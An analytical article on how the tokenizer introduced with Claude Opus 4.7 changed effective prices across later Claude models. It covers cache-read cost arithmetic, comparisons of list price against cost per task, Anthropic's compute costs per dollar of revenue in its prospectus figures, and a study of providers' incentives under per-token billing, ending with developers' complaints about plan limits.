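Another guess is that Opus 4.7 shares a base with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had released only to a limited group. In this account, Anthropic used a technique called distillation to train Opus 4.7 to imitate Mythos, and Opus took on the larger model's tokenizer as a result. Distillation is simplest when both models use the same vocabulary, because the smaller one can then be trained to match the larger one's probabilities for each next token. The evidence offered is that several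 of Opus 4.7's scores fall about halfway between those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos. Many kinds of training could produce such scores, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed the idea.

A finer tokenizer also gives the model more computation for the same text, because the model does a round of calculation for each token. This might help with difficult passages, but it would be an expensive way to improve a model, since Anthropic pays for the computing and customers pay for the tokens.

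### Why outsiders can't isolate the tokenizer's contribution

To find out how much the tokenizer improved Opus 4.7, a researcher would need two versions of the model that differ only in their tokenizers, with the same training text and the same later training on coding and instructions. Lopardo and colleagues could run this kind of experiment because their models are small. They note that such experiments can be prohibitively expensive, and only Anthropic has the data and methods to repeat one for Opus.

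Anthropic may have run smaller versions of the experiment before choosing the tokenizer, but it hasn't published any. All the public comparisons are between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as complete products. Opus 4.7 was also trained differently and decides when to think in a different way, so readers can't tell which change caused a higher score. Turning thinking off would remove only one of these differences.

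Anthropic's customers can't use the method in *Broken Tokens?* either. Zheng and colleagues could choose how to split the text because they had the models and their vocabularies on their own machines. Customers send text, and Anthropic's tokenizer splits it. They can measure what the new tokenizer costs them, but not how it affects the quality of the answers.

### When the lower list price costs more

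The gap between price per token and cost per task is wider when customers choose between providers. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32 percent of comparisons between two models, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash has a list price 80 percent below GPT-5.4's but cost 38 percent more across all the tasks.

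The 32 percent comes from the May revision, which includes tasks where a model works as an agent over several turns. The original March version covered nine kinds of task and found a lower rate, 21.8 percent (55 of 252 comparisons). The researchers ranked list prices by adding each model's input and output prices, then calculated the actual cost from the tokens each model used. Opus 4.6 had about twice the list price of Gemini 3.1 Pro but cost 35 percent less to run.

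In the March version, Chen and colleagues attributed most of the reversals to thinking tokens. Across the nine kinds of task, Opus 4.6 used 24 million thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 208 million. When they set the price of thinking tokens to zero, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8. The May revision adds the number of turns as another main cause. Some models took ten times as many turns as others on the same query.

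These differences are much larger than the tokenizer's. Claude's new tokenizer needs about 1.6 times as many tokens as OpenAI's for English news, while one model may use ten times as many thinking tokens as another for the same question. For a customer choosing a provider, how many thinking tokens a model uses therefore matters more than how it splits text. The move from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 wouldn't count as a reversal under the study's definition, because the two have the same list price.

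The study also found that when the same model received the same query several times, the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. A developer who runs a task once on each Opus model could easily see a cost difference, in either direction, larger than any the tokenizer would cause.

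## Prices and token counts of later Claude models

Opus users paid the higher effective price for a little over five months. Anthropic kept the new tokenizer and the $5/$25 list price for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, then cut the price to $4/$20 with Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Opus 5.5 also has the new tokenizer, so input and output for typical text still cost about 4 percent more than on Opus 4.6, but cache reads cost about half as much. Sonnet users did not face a general increase, because Anthropic lowered the list price when it changed Sonnet's tokenizer.

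### Which models have the new tokenizer

CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, cites an Anthropic note that models from Claude 4.7 onward use the newer tokenizer and produce roughly 30 percent more tokens for the same text. *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's developer notes as saying that the same text on Sonnet 5, the company's mid-priced model, produces "approximately 30% more tokens than on Claude Sonnet 4.6".

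Willison also counted the tokens in four documents with both Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5. The two counts differed by six tokens on a text of about 3,350 tokens and by five on a Python file of about 56,000. If the tokenizers were different, the gap should grow with the length of the text. A small, nearly constant gap more likely comes from the tokens that wrap each message.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's figures for tool descriptions. In early October, Anthropic listed about 4,520 tokens for a set of computer-control tools on Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and the more expensive Fable 5, and about 4,590 on Sonnet 5. For a longer set of browser tools, the counts were about 6,610 and 6,670. Sonnet 5's counts are 60 to 70 tokens higher, but all the totals include a short system prompt that can differ between models.

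| Model | Evidence that it has the new tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Same counts as Sonnet 5 (Playcode) |
| Sonnet 5 | Within six tokens of Opus 4.7 on four documents (Willison) |
| Opus 5 and Fable 5 | Same counts as Opus 4.8 for two sets of tools (Anthropic) |
| Opus 5.5 | Same tokenizer as Sonnet 5 (Serval) |
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's general statements about Claude 4.7 and later |

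The evidence is weakest for the last row, which has no separate counts. *【Day 11】新世代 tokenizer* (Chill 77, 2026), a Chinese-language guide that cites Anthropic's token-counting documentation, also places Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in the new tokenizer generation.

Claude Mythos Preview, the limited-release model, probably also has the new tokenizer. In its November price list, Anthropic groups it with "Claude 4.7 and later models" and gives one token count for all of them. The shared count fits the guess that Opus 4.7 took its tokenizer from Mythos, but it doesn't show that Anthropic trained one model to imitate the other.

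### List prices and effective prices

The effective prices in this table are what a customer pays for text that would be a million tokens under the old tokenizer. For models with the new tokenizer, they are the list prices multiplied by 1.3. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 use the old tokenizer, so their prices need no adjustment.

| Model | Released in 2026 | List price | Cache read | Effective price | Effective cache read |
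|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | | $5/$25 | $0.50 | $5/$25 | $0.50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | $5/$25 | $0.50 | $6.50/$32.50 | $0.65 |
| Opus 4.8 | by 9 June | $5/$25 | $0.50 | $6.50/$32.50 | $0.65 |
| Opus 5 | July | $5/$25 | $0.50 | $6.50/$32.50 | $0.65 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4/$20 | $0.20 | $5.20/$26 | $0.26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | | $3/$15 | $0.30 | $3/$15 | $0.30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | $2/$10 | $0.20 | $2.60/$13 | $0.26 |
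| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | $2/$10 | $0.10 | $2.60/$13 | $0.13 |
| Haiku 4.5 | | $1/$5 | $0.10 | $1/$5 | $0.10 |
| Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 7 October | $0.10/$0.50 | $0.01 | $0.13/$0.65 | $0.013 |
| Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | 7 October | $0.50/$2.50 | $0.05 | $0.65/$3.25 | $0.065 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | $10/$50 | $1.00 | $13/$65 | $1.30 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10/$50 | $0.25 | $13/$65 | $0.33 |
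| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $8/$40 | $0.20 | $10.40/$52 | $0.26 |

The September price cut helps only users who move to Opus 5.5. CloudZero points out that a team that stays on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 pays 25 percent more per token than it would on Opus 5.5, and two and a half times as much per cache read.

Anthropic mostly justified its prices by what it costs to finish a task. When it released Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus, it argued that customers would get a "lower overall cost per task", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic also pointed out that Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* says cache reads make up a large share of the cost of long-running agentic work. None of these explanations concerns the tokenizer.

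Competition is another possible reason for the November cut. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) places it in the context of an industry price war in the run-up to Anthropic's stock market listing. Fable 5.2's list price is 20 percent below that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which implies $10/$50 for Astra. But a million Claude tokens hold less text. If Astra has the same tokenizer as OpenAI's GPT-5 models, Serval's counts imply that English news that takes a million tokens on Astra would take about 1.62 million on Fable 5.2. Sending it would cost $12.96 on Fable 5.2 and $10 on Astra.

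### Opus 5.5 against Opus 4.6

CloudZero warns teams still on Opus 4.6 that a lower price applied to more tokens "can quietly cancel itself". For fresh input, cache writes and output, the list price fell by 20 percent, but the same text uses about 30 percent more tokens, so the customer pays about 4 percent more. Cache reads cost less for the same text because Anthropic cut their price by 60 percent.

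Let *c* be the share of an Opus 4.6 bill that goes on cache reads and *r* the token ratio. Opus 5.5 charges 80 percent of the old price for most tokens and 40 percent for cache reads, so for the same text:

Opus 5.5 bill ÷ Opus 4.6 bill = r × (0.8 − 0.4c)

At a ratio of 1.3, the two bills are equal when cache reads make up about 8 percent of the old one. Most coding agents are well above that. The table applies the formula to four workloads, with the Opus 4.6 bill set at 100:

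| Workload | Cache reads as share of bill | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 0% | 100 | 130 | 104 |
| Anthropic's one-hour coding session | 4% | 100 | 130 | 102 |
| Ray's 80-turn session, with missing cache writes added | 45% | 100 | 130 | 80 |
| Ward's Claude Code records | about 54% | 100 | 130 | 76 |

The last row comes from *Tokens: the atom of everything*, in which the blogger Philip Ward (2026) analyzed 1.55 billion tokens from his own Claude Code transcripts. At Opus 5 rates, output would have made up 16 percent of the cost and the cache 84 percent. At Opus 5.5 rates, output would have made up 22 percent and the cache 78 percent.

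Those shares imply that the same tokens would cost about 42 percent less than on Opus 5, or between 39 and 45 percent less allowing for rounding. Output that accounted for $16 of a $100 bill costs $12.80 after the 20 percent cut, and if that is 22 percent of the new bill, the whole bill is about $58. A saving of that size is possible only if cache reads made up roughly half of the original bill.

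For a user like Ward, the September prices more than offset the tokenizer's added cost. A developer who sends new documents each time and caches nothing would still pay slightly more than on Opus 4.6, unless Opus 5.5 uses less text to do the same work.

### Sonnet and Haiku

Sonnet 5 nearly repeated the Opus 4.7 change. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), the $2/$10 price was an introductory offer through 31 August, after which the model would cost $3/$15, the same as Sonnet 4.6. Willison described the result as "effectively a 30% price increase", which would have made the planned price equivalent to $3.90/$19.50.

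The increase may never have taken effect, and if it did, it did not last. On 28 September, four weeks after the offer was due to end, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) listed both Sonnet 5 and its successor at $2/$10. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Rolls Out Second Claude 5.5 Model As It Builds Toward IPO* (2026), a Reuters story, also reported that the price was unchanged.

A user who moves from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 at $2/$10 pays about 13 percent less for the same typical text. The token ratio would have to exceed 1.5 to cancel the discount, and Ray, Willison and Playcode found no document with a ratio that high. *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model* (Riley, 2026) reports that Anthropic also halved the cache-read price for Sonnet 5.5 in October.

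After adjusting for the tokenizer, Haiku 5.5 is 87 percent cheaper than Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and 35 percent cheaper for longer ones, which cost five times as much per token as short ones. The tokenizer can push a document over that limit, so a small difference in length can have a large effect on the saving. At a ratio of 1.3, a document of 80,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5 would take about 104,000 on Haiku 5.5 and cost 5.2 cents to send, while one of 76,000 tokens would take 98,800 and cost about 1 cent. Either document would cost about 8 cents on Haiku 4.5.

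### Effective prices for code and other text

The multiplier of 1.3 is an average, and the token ratio varies by kind of text. This table shows the effective input price recalculated with ratios that Willison and Ray measured. The output price is five times the input price in every case. For comparison, the input price is $5 for Opus 4.6 and $3 for Sonnet 4.6.

| Text | Token ratio | Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5 and 5.5 |
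|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 1.01 | $5.05 | $4.04 | $2.02 |
| Python | 1.27 | $6.35 | $5.08 | $2.54 |
| Mixed Claude Code content | 1.325 | $6.63 | $5.30 | $2.65 |
| Spanish, Universal Declaration | 1.33 | $6.65 | $5.32 | $2.66 |
| English, Universal Declaration | 1.42 | $7.10 | $5.68 | $2.84 |
| Technical documentation | 1.47 | $7.35 | $5.88 | $2.94 |

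For fresh input and output, Opus 5.5 costs the same as Opus 4.6 when the token ratio is 1.25. The ratio for code is usually slightly higher. Python costs about 2 percent more and mixed Claude Code content 6 percent more, before any saving on cache reads. English technical documentation costs 18 percent more. Users writing in Chinese get almost the entire 20 percent price cut because the tokenizer barely changed their token counts.

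With caching, even text with a high token ratio can be cheaper on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 4.6. At a ratio of 1.47, the two cost the same if cache reads made up about 30 percent of the Opus 4.6 bill. The share in Ray's 80-turn session is well above that. At his measured ratio of 1.325, the session costs $7.37 on Opus 4.6, $9.76 on Opus 4.7 and about $6.04 on Opus 5.5, if all three models read and write the same text.

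### Cost per task after Opus 4.7

Opus 4.8 was no cheaper than Opus 4.7, but it may have completed more work for the same money. Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 performed better on coding tasks while using about as many tokens, with both models at their default effort.

Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less to run than Opus 5 for typical workloads billed by the token. It attributes this to lower prices and fewer tokens per task, but doesn't break the estimate down on its product page. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (Franzen, 2026) gives the same explanation.

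Caching determines how much of a 40 percent saving must come from greater efficiency. Without caching, the new prices alone save 20 percent, and the model would have to use 25 percent fewer tokens to bring the saving to 40 percent. If cache reads make up half of the Opus 5 bill, the new prices alone save 40 percent. Ward's records fit this second case, so a 40 percent drop in his bill would not show that Opus 5.5 works more efficiently.

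Effort settings also complicate the estimate. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists medium as the default for Opus 5.5, whereas Opus 4.8 defaulted to high. Some of the reduction in tokens could come from the lower setting, although the same label can mean different amounts of thinking on different models.

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 cost up to 30 percent less per task than Sonnet 5 in its own testing. The two models had the same prices at the time, so the saving must come from using fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them. With Fable 5.1, by contrast, the cache-read price fell by 75 percent, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the base price stayed at $10/$50.

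*Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the saving on Fable 5.1 at up to 45 percent. A 75 percent cut in the cache-read price produces that saving if cache reads are 60 percent of the bill. In paddo's Claude Code transcripts, cache reads were 67 percent of the bill on Fable 5, so the same cut would save about half if token use didn't change. The cut didn't apply to subscribers, who pay a flat fee.

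*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), an article on the November release, gives some of the few dollar figures for cost per task. The figures come from Anthropic's system card and cover FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code changes are good enough to merge into real open-source projects. Fable 5.2 at high effort cost an average of $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5 at max effort cost $12.82 and scored almost the same.

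Fable costs twice as much as Opus for fresh input and output, and the same for cache reads. It cost about half as much per task, so it must have used between a quarter and a half as many tokens, assuming a similar mix. However, the comparison favors Fable because Opus ran at its most expensive setting. Franzen notes that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work.

The effort level affected cost much more than the tokenizer did. Raising Fable 5.2 from high to max increased the average cost per task from $6.72 to $44.70, and the model scored lower at max than at the cheaper xhigh setting.

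## Anthropic's costs and whether the tokenizer raised its margin

In the quarter when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, its computing costs per dollar of revenue fell from about 72 cents to 48. Many Opus users were by then paying more for the same text, which added to revenue, but the new tokenizer probably accounts for no more than about 4 cents of the 24-cent fall. Anthropic's total spending on computing rose by almost two thirds that quarter, while revenue grew much faster for other reasons.

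### The May projections and the later accounts

According to Kwok's *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, The Wall Street Journal published Anthropic's investor figures on 20 May. The figures included the two compute ratios that The Decoder quoted (71 cents for the first quarter and a projected 56 cents for the second) and a projected operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion.

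Anthropic made these projections about halfway through the second quarter. At 56 cents per dollar of revenue, computing would cost about $6.1 billion on revenue of $10.9 billion. For the first quarter, 71 cents per dollar on the $4.8 billion of revenue that Kwok gives comes to about $3.4 billion, so Anthropic expected its computing bill to grow by about 80 percent. The Decoder's wording, that Anthropic "cut its own compute costs" to 56 cents per dollar of revenue, correctly describes the ratio but could leave readers thinking that Anthropic was spending less.

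Anthropic published accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, dated 26 October. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amendment added third-quarter figures and that the 2026 figures are unaudited.

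EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives first-half revenue of $16.286 billion and, as its title indicates, compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, gives revenue by quarter, the third-quarter compute expense, and a ratio of revenue to compute expense of 2.08 for the second quarter. The remaining figures follow by division and subtraction:

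- Second-quarter compute: $11.555 billion ÷ 2.08 = $5.56 billion
- First-quarter compute: $8.945 billion − $5.56 billion = $3.39 billion

| Period | Revenue (billions) | Compute and infrastructure (billions) | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.163 | $2.334 | $2.01 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.382 | $2.047 | $1.48 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.731 | $3.39 | $0.72 |
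| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.555 | $5.56 | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 | $9.863 | $0.58 |

Two other reports agree with the derived figures. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) found that compute costs rose 64 percent from the first quarter to the second, which matches the increase from $3.39 billion to $5.56 billion. In *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, Dina (2026) gives the ratios as 48 percent for the second quarter and 58 percent for the third.

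In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was about $650 million higher than it had projected in May, and its computing cost was about $550 million lower. Computing therefore cost 8 cents less per dollar of revenue than projected.

### Different definitions of profit and margin

The May ratio and the one in the accounts seem to measure the same thing, because they differ by only about a cent for the first quarter, which had already ended by May.

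The profit figures are less comparable. Analytics Drift's *Today's signal* notes that the projected $559 million excluded stock-based pay. Anthropic's reported operating profit of $974 million was calculated after deducting that expense. Its adjusted operating profit, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable donations of stock, was about $2.2 billion, a margin of 19 percent. On the closest available definition, Anthropic made roughly four times the profit it had projected.

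Sacra warns against treating the compute ratio as a measure of gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, because the compute expense also covers work other than answering customers' requests. Some readers have made this mistake. PitchBook (2026) estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44 percent, which is what remains after subtracting 56 cents from a dollar.

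That other work is most of the total. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives an estimate, based on the prospectus, that less than a third of first-half computing went to serving customers. A third of $8.945 billion is just under $3 billion, or 18 cents per dollar of first-half revenue, so the computing used to serve customers cost less than that. The margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* is much higher than PitchBook's, but it would fit these numbers if it counts only the cost of serving customers.

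### Why the ratio fell and then rose

Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it can't change its costs much in the short run. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that has to pay for its leased planes whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic filled its capacity in the second quarter, when revenue rose 144 percent from the first quarter while computing costs rose 64 percent.

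Most of the new revenue came from coding tools and from agents that work on their own for long periods, according to The Decoder's account of the Wall Street Journal report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth and got far more. At times demand exceeded what Anthropic could serve, and it limited some users' access.

A temporary discount probably helped too. Citing SpaceX's prospectus, Analytics Drift reports that Anthropic paid SpaceX a reduced rate for computing in May and June as it began using the company's data center. The full rate is $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic would otherwise have paid the full rate in both months and the discount was 50 percent, it saved $1.25 billion, or 11 cents per dollar of second-quarter revenue. The actual discount may have been different, but this contract could have affected the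 ratio more than the tokenizer did.

In the third quarter, computing costs grew 77 percent while revenue grew 47 percent, so computing costs per dollar of revenue went back up to 58 cents. Anthropic attributes the quarter's $567 million operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The donation charge is not part of the compute ratio.

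Anthropic doesn't say how much more the short-term capacity costs. It would have had to spend about $1.7 billion less to keep the ratio at 48 cents. Short-term pricing would explain the entire rise if the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long-term contracts, a premium of about 50 percent. Dina reports that Anthropic plans to replace this capacity with cheaper, long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open.

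Lower prices also raised the ratio. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. With that amount added back, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.56 billion and the ratio 56 cents. The ratio rises when price cuts reduce revenue, just as it falls when higher bills increase revenue.

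### How much the tokenizer could have contributed

The tokenizer's effect on revenue depends on how much of it came from affected models and how much higher those customers' bills were. If *a* is the affected share of revenue *R*, and *b* is the increase in the bills, the additional revenue is:

extra revenue = a × R × b ÷ (1 + b)

Suppose that half of second-quarter revenue, or $5.78 billion of $11.555 billion, came from Opus 4.7 after its release on 16 April, and that bills were 17 percent higher, as in Jellyfish's estimate. That revenue already includes the increase, so dividing it by 1.17 gives the $4.94 billion these customers would have paid without it. The upgrade would then have brought in about $840 million.

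The $840 million is close to the whole operating profit for the quarter, but only 12 percent of the $6.8 billion by which revenue grew from the first quarter. If Anthropic had spent the same amount on computing and received $840 million less, it would have spent 52 cents on computing per dollar of revenue instead of 48. The increase in bills would then account for about 4 cents, or 16 percent, of the 24-cent fall.

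The share of one half is an assumption and may be too high. About 21 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from subscriptions, which a new tokenizer doesn't make more expensive. The other 79 percent includes revenue from customers who used Sonnet or Haiku, stayed on Opus 4.6, or bought Opus in the two weeks before the release. On the other hand, 17 percent is well below the increase of about a third from the tokenizer alone.

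The tokenizer could explain at most half of the fall in the ratio. If every customer who paid by usage had been on Opus 4.7 for the entire quarter and paid 33 percent more, the additional revenue would have been about $2.3 billion, and without it the ratio would have been 60 cents.

These calculations also assume that customers would have bought the same amount of text at the lower effective price. Some would probably have bought more, and others may have left because of the higher bills. Either effect would mean that Anthropic gained less than the formula implies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links slower third-quarter growth partly to users' dislike of Opus 4.7 and its two successors, but it discusses their quality, not their price.

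The timing also makes the tokenizer unlikely to be the main cause. The ratio fell from $1.48 in the third quarter of 2025 to 72 cents in the first quarter of 2026, when every generally available Claude model still used the old tokenizer. It then rose in the third quarter of 2026, when Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 all used the new one. Rapid growth and the price of computing capacity better explain both the fall and the rise.

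### Extra tokens take extra computing

The estimate of 4 cents leaves out the cost of processing the additional tokens. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), a study of how per-token billing affects providers' incentives, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that the cost of generating an answer rises in proportion to its number of tokens. They base this on earlier measurements of energy use and their own experiments. Input tokens are cheaper to process, but longer input also takes more computing.

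If serving costs do rise in proportion, a finer tokenizer doesn't change the percentage margin on serving customers. This example uses 18 cents per dollar, the upper limit from the first-half figures, and a token ratio of 1.33:

| For the same text | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Computing to serve it | $0.18 | $0.24 |
| Left over | $0.82 | $1.09 |
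| Left over, as a share of the price | 82% | 82% |

The margin on serving customers stays at 82 percent, but Anthropic has 27 cents more to spend on research and everything else. The operating margin of the whole company does rise, because research costs don't grow with the number of tokens customers use and now make up a smaller share of revenue.

The next table applies this to the compute ratio. The middle column shows the result if the additional tokens cost nothing to process, and the last column shows the result if they cost 18 cents per dollar of extra revenue.

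| Share of second-quarter revenue affected, and rise in bills | Cents off the ratio, no extra computing | Cents off the ratio, with extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent of revenue, bills up 17 percent | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 50 percent of revenue, bills up 17 percent | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 50 percent of revenue, bills up 33 percent | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| 79 percent of revenue, bills up 33 percent | 11.7 | 7.3 |

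In the second row, which seems the most realistic, the contribution drops from nearly 4 cents to a little over 2, or 10 percent of the fall.

It could also be zero, because Anthropic was short of capacity that spring. Suppose its machines can process a fixed number of tokens per day for customers, and customers want more than that. Anthropic then sells every token it can produce at the list price, whichever tokenizer it uses. A finer tokenizer fits less text into the same number of tokens, so customers get less for their money and some requests have to wait, but revenue doesn't change. This is also an extreme case, because demand exceeded capacity only at times and Anthropic could have moved machines from research to serving customers.

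Other costs may rise when customers pay more. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each company. If the companies take a percentage of sales, Anthropic keeps only part of any extra revenue from customers who buy through them.

### Billing by the token and by the character

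Artola Velasco and colleagues describe a different way for a provider to earn more from the same text: billing for tokens the model never produced. In their example, a model answers a question with "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could tell the customer it used four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer gets the same word either way and can't see which tokens the model used.

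In their model, the provider earns a fixed price *p* for each token it reports and pays a cost *c* for each token the model generates:

profit = p × tokens reported − c × tokens generated

An honest provider earns 2p − 2c on "Damascus", and a dishonest one earns 4p − 2c. The customer values the text, not its tokens, so the provider can raise its revenue without giving the customer any less.

One remedy is to make providers reveal the probabilities from which the model chose each token, so that customers could dispute a split the model was very unlikely to produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is computationally hard, but a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple algorithm that looks for longer splits that are still plausible, and tested it on open models from the Llama,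 Gemma and Ministral families. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the algorithm.

Their other remedy is to charge a fixed price per character. They prove that the incentive to misreport disappears only if a token's price is proportional to its number of characters. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it, so reporting more tokens earns nothing extra.

The April tokenizer change differs from misreporting because Opus 4.7 processes the additional tokens, Anthropic announced the change, and customers could count the tokens in their own text before switching. None of the evidence on the new tokenizer suggests that Anthropic bills for tokens its models don't process, but customers couldn't easily prove such billing because Anthropic reports only a total.

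In the notation above, a redesign that really splits "Damascus" into four tokens earns 4p − 4c, which is only slightly less than the dishonest provider makes if *c* is 18 percent of *p* or lower. At 18 percent, the honest two-token answer earns 1.64 times the price of one token, the redesign 3.28 times and the false report 3.64 times. So billing by the token also gives an honest provider a reason to prefer a finer tokenizer, as long as it has spare capacity and customers don't cut back. Anthropic didn't necessarily act on this incentive, and may have changed the tokenizer for technical reasons.

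A price per character would also have made the April change visible on the price list. The price of $25 per million output tokens worked out to $5.95 per million characters on Opus 4.6 and $8.06 on Opus 4.7, at the averages Burkert and colleagues measured for English. Anthropic would have had to either announce a 35 percent increase or pay for the additional computing itself.

Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a per-character price would make a provider's margin vary from token to token, because a long token would bring in more money than a short one but cost about as much to generate. The margin would also vary between languages. A million characters of Chinese output costs about $27 on Opus 4.7, because the tokenizer uses more than one token per character. At the English price of $8.06, Anthropic would receive less than a third as much for the same computing. The researchers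 show how a provider can keep its average margin when it switches to per-character pricing, but some customers would pay more and others less.

### A price rise or a trade-off

The Decoder's phrase "hidden price driver" implies that Anthropic raised prices without appearing to. The opposite view is that Anthropic made a technical trade-off, accepting more tokens for the same text in exchange for a better model, and told customers about it. Both views are partly right.

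The effective price went up for most English text and code, and Anthropic hasn't shown how much of the improvement in Opus 4.7 came from the tokenizer. The additional computing doesn't justify the whole increase either. If serving customers takes at most 18 cents of each dollar, a third more tokens raises the cost of serving the same text by at most 6 percent of the old price, while the customer pays 33 percent more.

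Anthropic could have passed on only its additional serving costs by cutting the list price to about $4/$20 when it released Opus 4.7. It charged that price for Opus 5.5 five months later, though nothing indicates that it arrived at the price this way. The calculation assumes that Opus costs as much to serve, per dollar of revenue, as Anthropic's models do on average. It also assumes that Anthropic had spare capacity, which it often didn't that spring.

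Anthropic probably wasn't trying to hide a price increase, since it disclosed the change in the release announcement and let customers stay on Opus 4.6. Charging more for a better model is ordinary business, and customers pay for research as well as the electricity used to answer them. Some customers also got more finished work for the same money.

"An announced increase in the effective price" describes the change better than either label. Anthropic's disclosure was weakest on the size of the increase, because the stated range was too low for much of what people send to coding agents. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic made the change to raise its margin. The fall in the compute ratio isn't direct evidence either, because most of it has other causes.

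Anthropic could settle the size of the effect with data it hasn't published. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the prospectus doesn't give the number of tokens Anthropic's models processed for customers, or the revenue and cost per token. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require these figures from AI companies, as it already requires oil producers to report their output and their average price and cost per barrel.

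They also ask for a common definition of a token. The April change shows that one is necessary. Because each company counts in its own tokens, Anthropic could have reported about a third more tokens for the same English text and code, and investors would have seen growth even though customers had sent and received no more text than before.

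## How customers reacted in words and in spending

In the first days after the release, many developers complained that Opus 4.7 cost too much or used up their plans too quickly, and several said they would return to an older model. But by July, about four fifths of the Opus spending in one set of company billing data went to models with the new tokenizer. Individual subscribers pay a flat fee, so they faced a smaller allowance rather than a larger bill. Anthropic raised their limits twice in the first month.

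### Complaints about price and limits

Ray's token counts prompted a large discussion on Hacker News on 17 and 18 April. A commenter called the change "the backdoor way of raising prices" and compared it to ice cream companies shrinking the box. Another recalled sweet sellers in Kolkata who made their sweets smaller when ingredients became more expensive. The comparison fits because the list price stayed the same while a million tokens of English or code now held less text. But Anthropic published a range for the increase in token counts on the day of the release, and companies that shrink a box don't usually announce it.

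Jellyfish wrote that Anthropic "quietly raised Opus prices", although the same post includes Anthropic's stated range. Jellyfish also warned that a company's heaviest AI users may have gone from spending $90 per pull request (a proposed code change) to more than $125, a rise of at least 39 percent. At the 17 percent average increase Jellyfish measured, $90 would become about $105.

A Hacker News commenter said that about two weeks earlier, some requests to Opus 4.6 had used more tokens than the counting service predicted, and concluded that Anthropic had been testing Opus 4.7 on traffic meant for Opus 4.6. If that is correct, a few customers paid for the higher token counts before the announcement, which would weaken the defense that Anthropic disclosed the change in time. However, the counting service gives only an estimate, so a mismatch could have other causes.

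At least six commenters said they were reaching their plan limits unusually fast. One on the Pro plan got three or four turns of work on a spreadsheet before running out. Another said a single request for a small app used 70 percent of an allowance, and a third reached the limit of the $200 plan for the first time.

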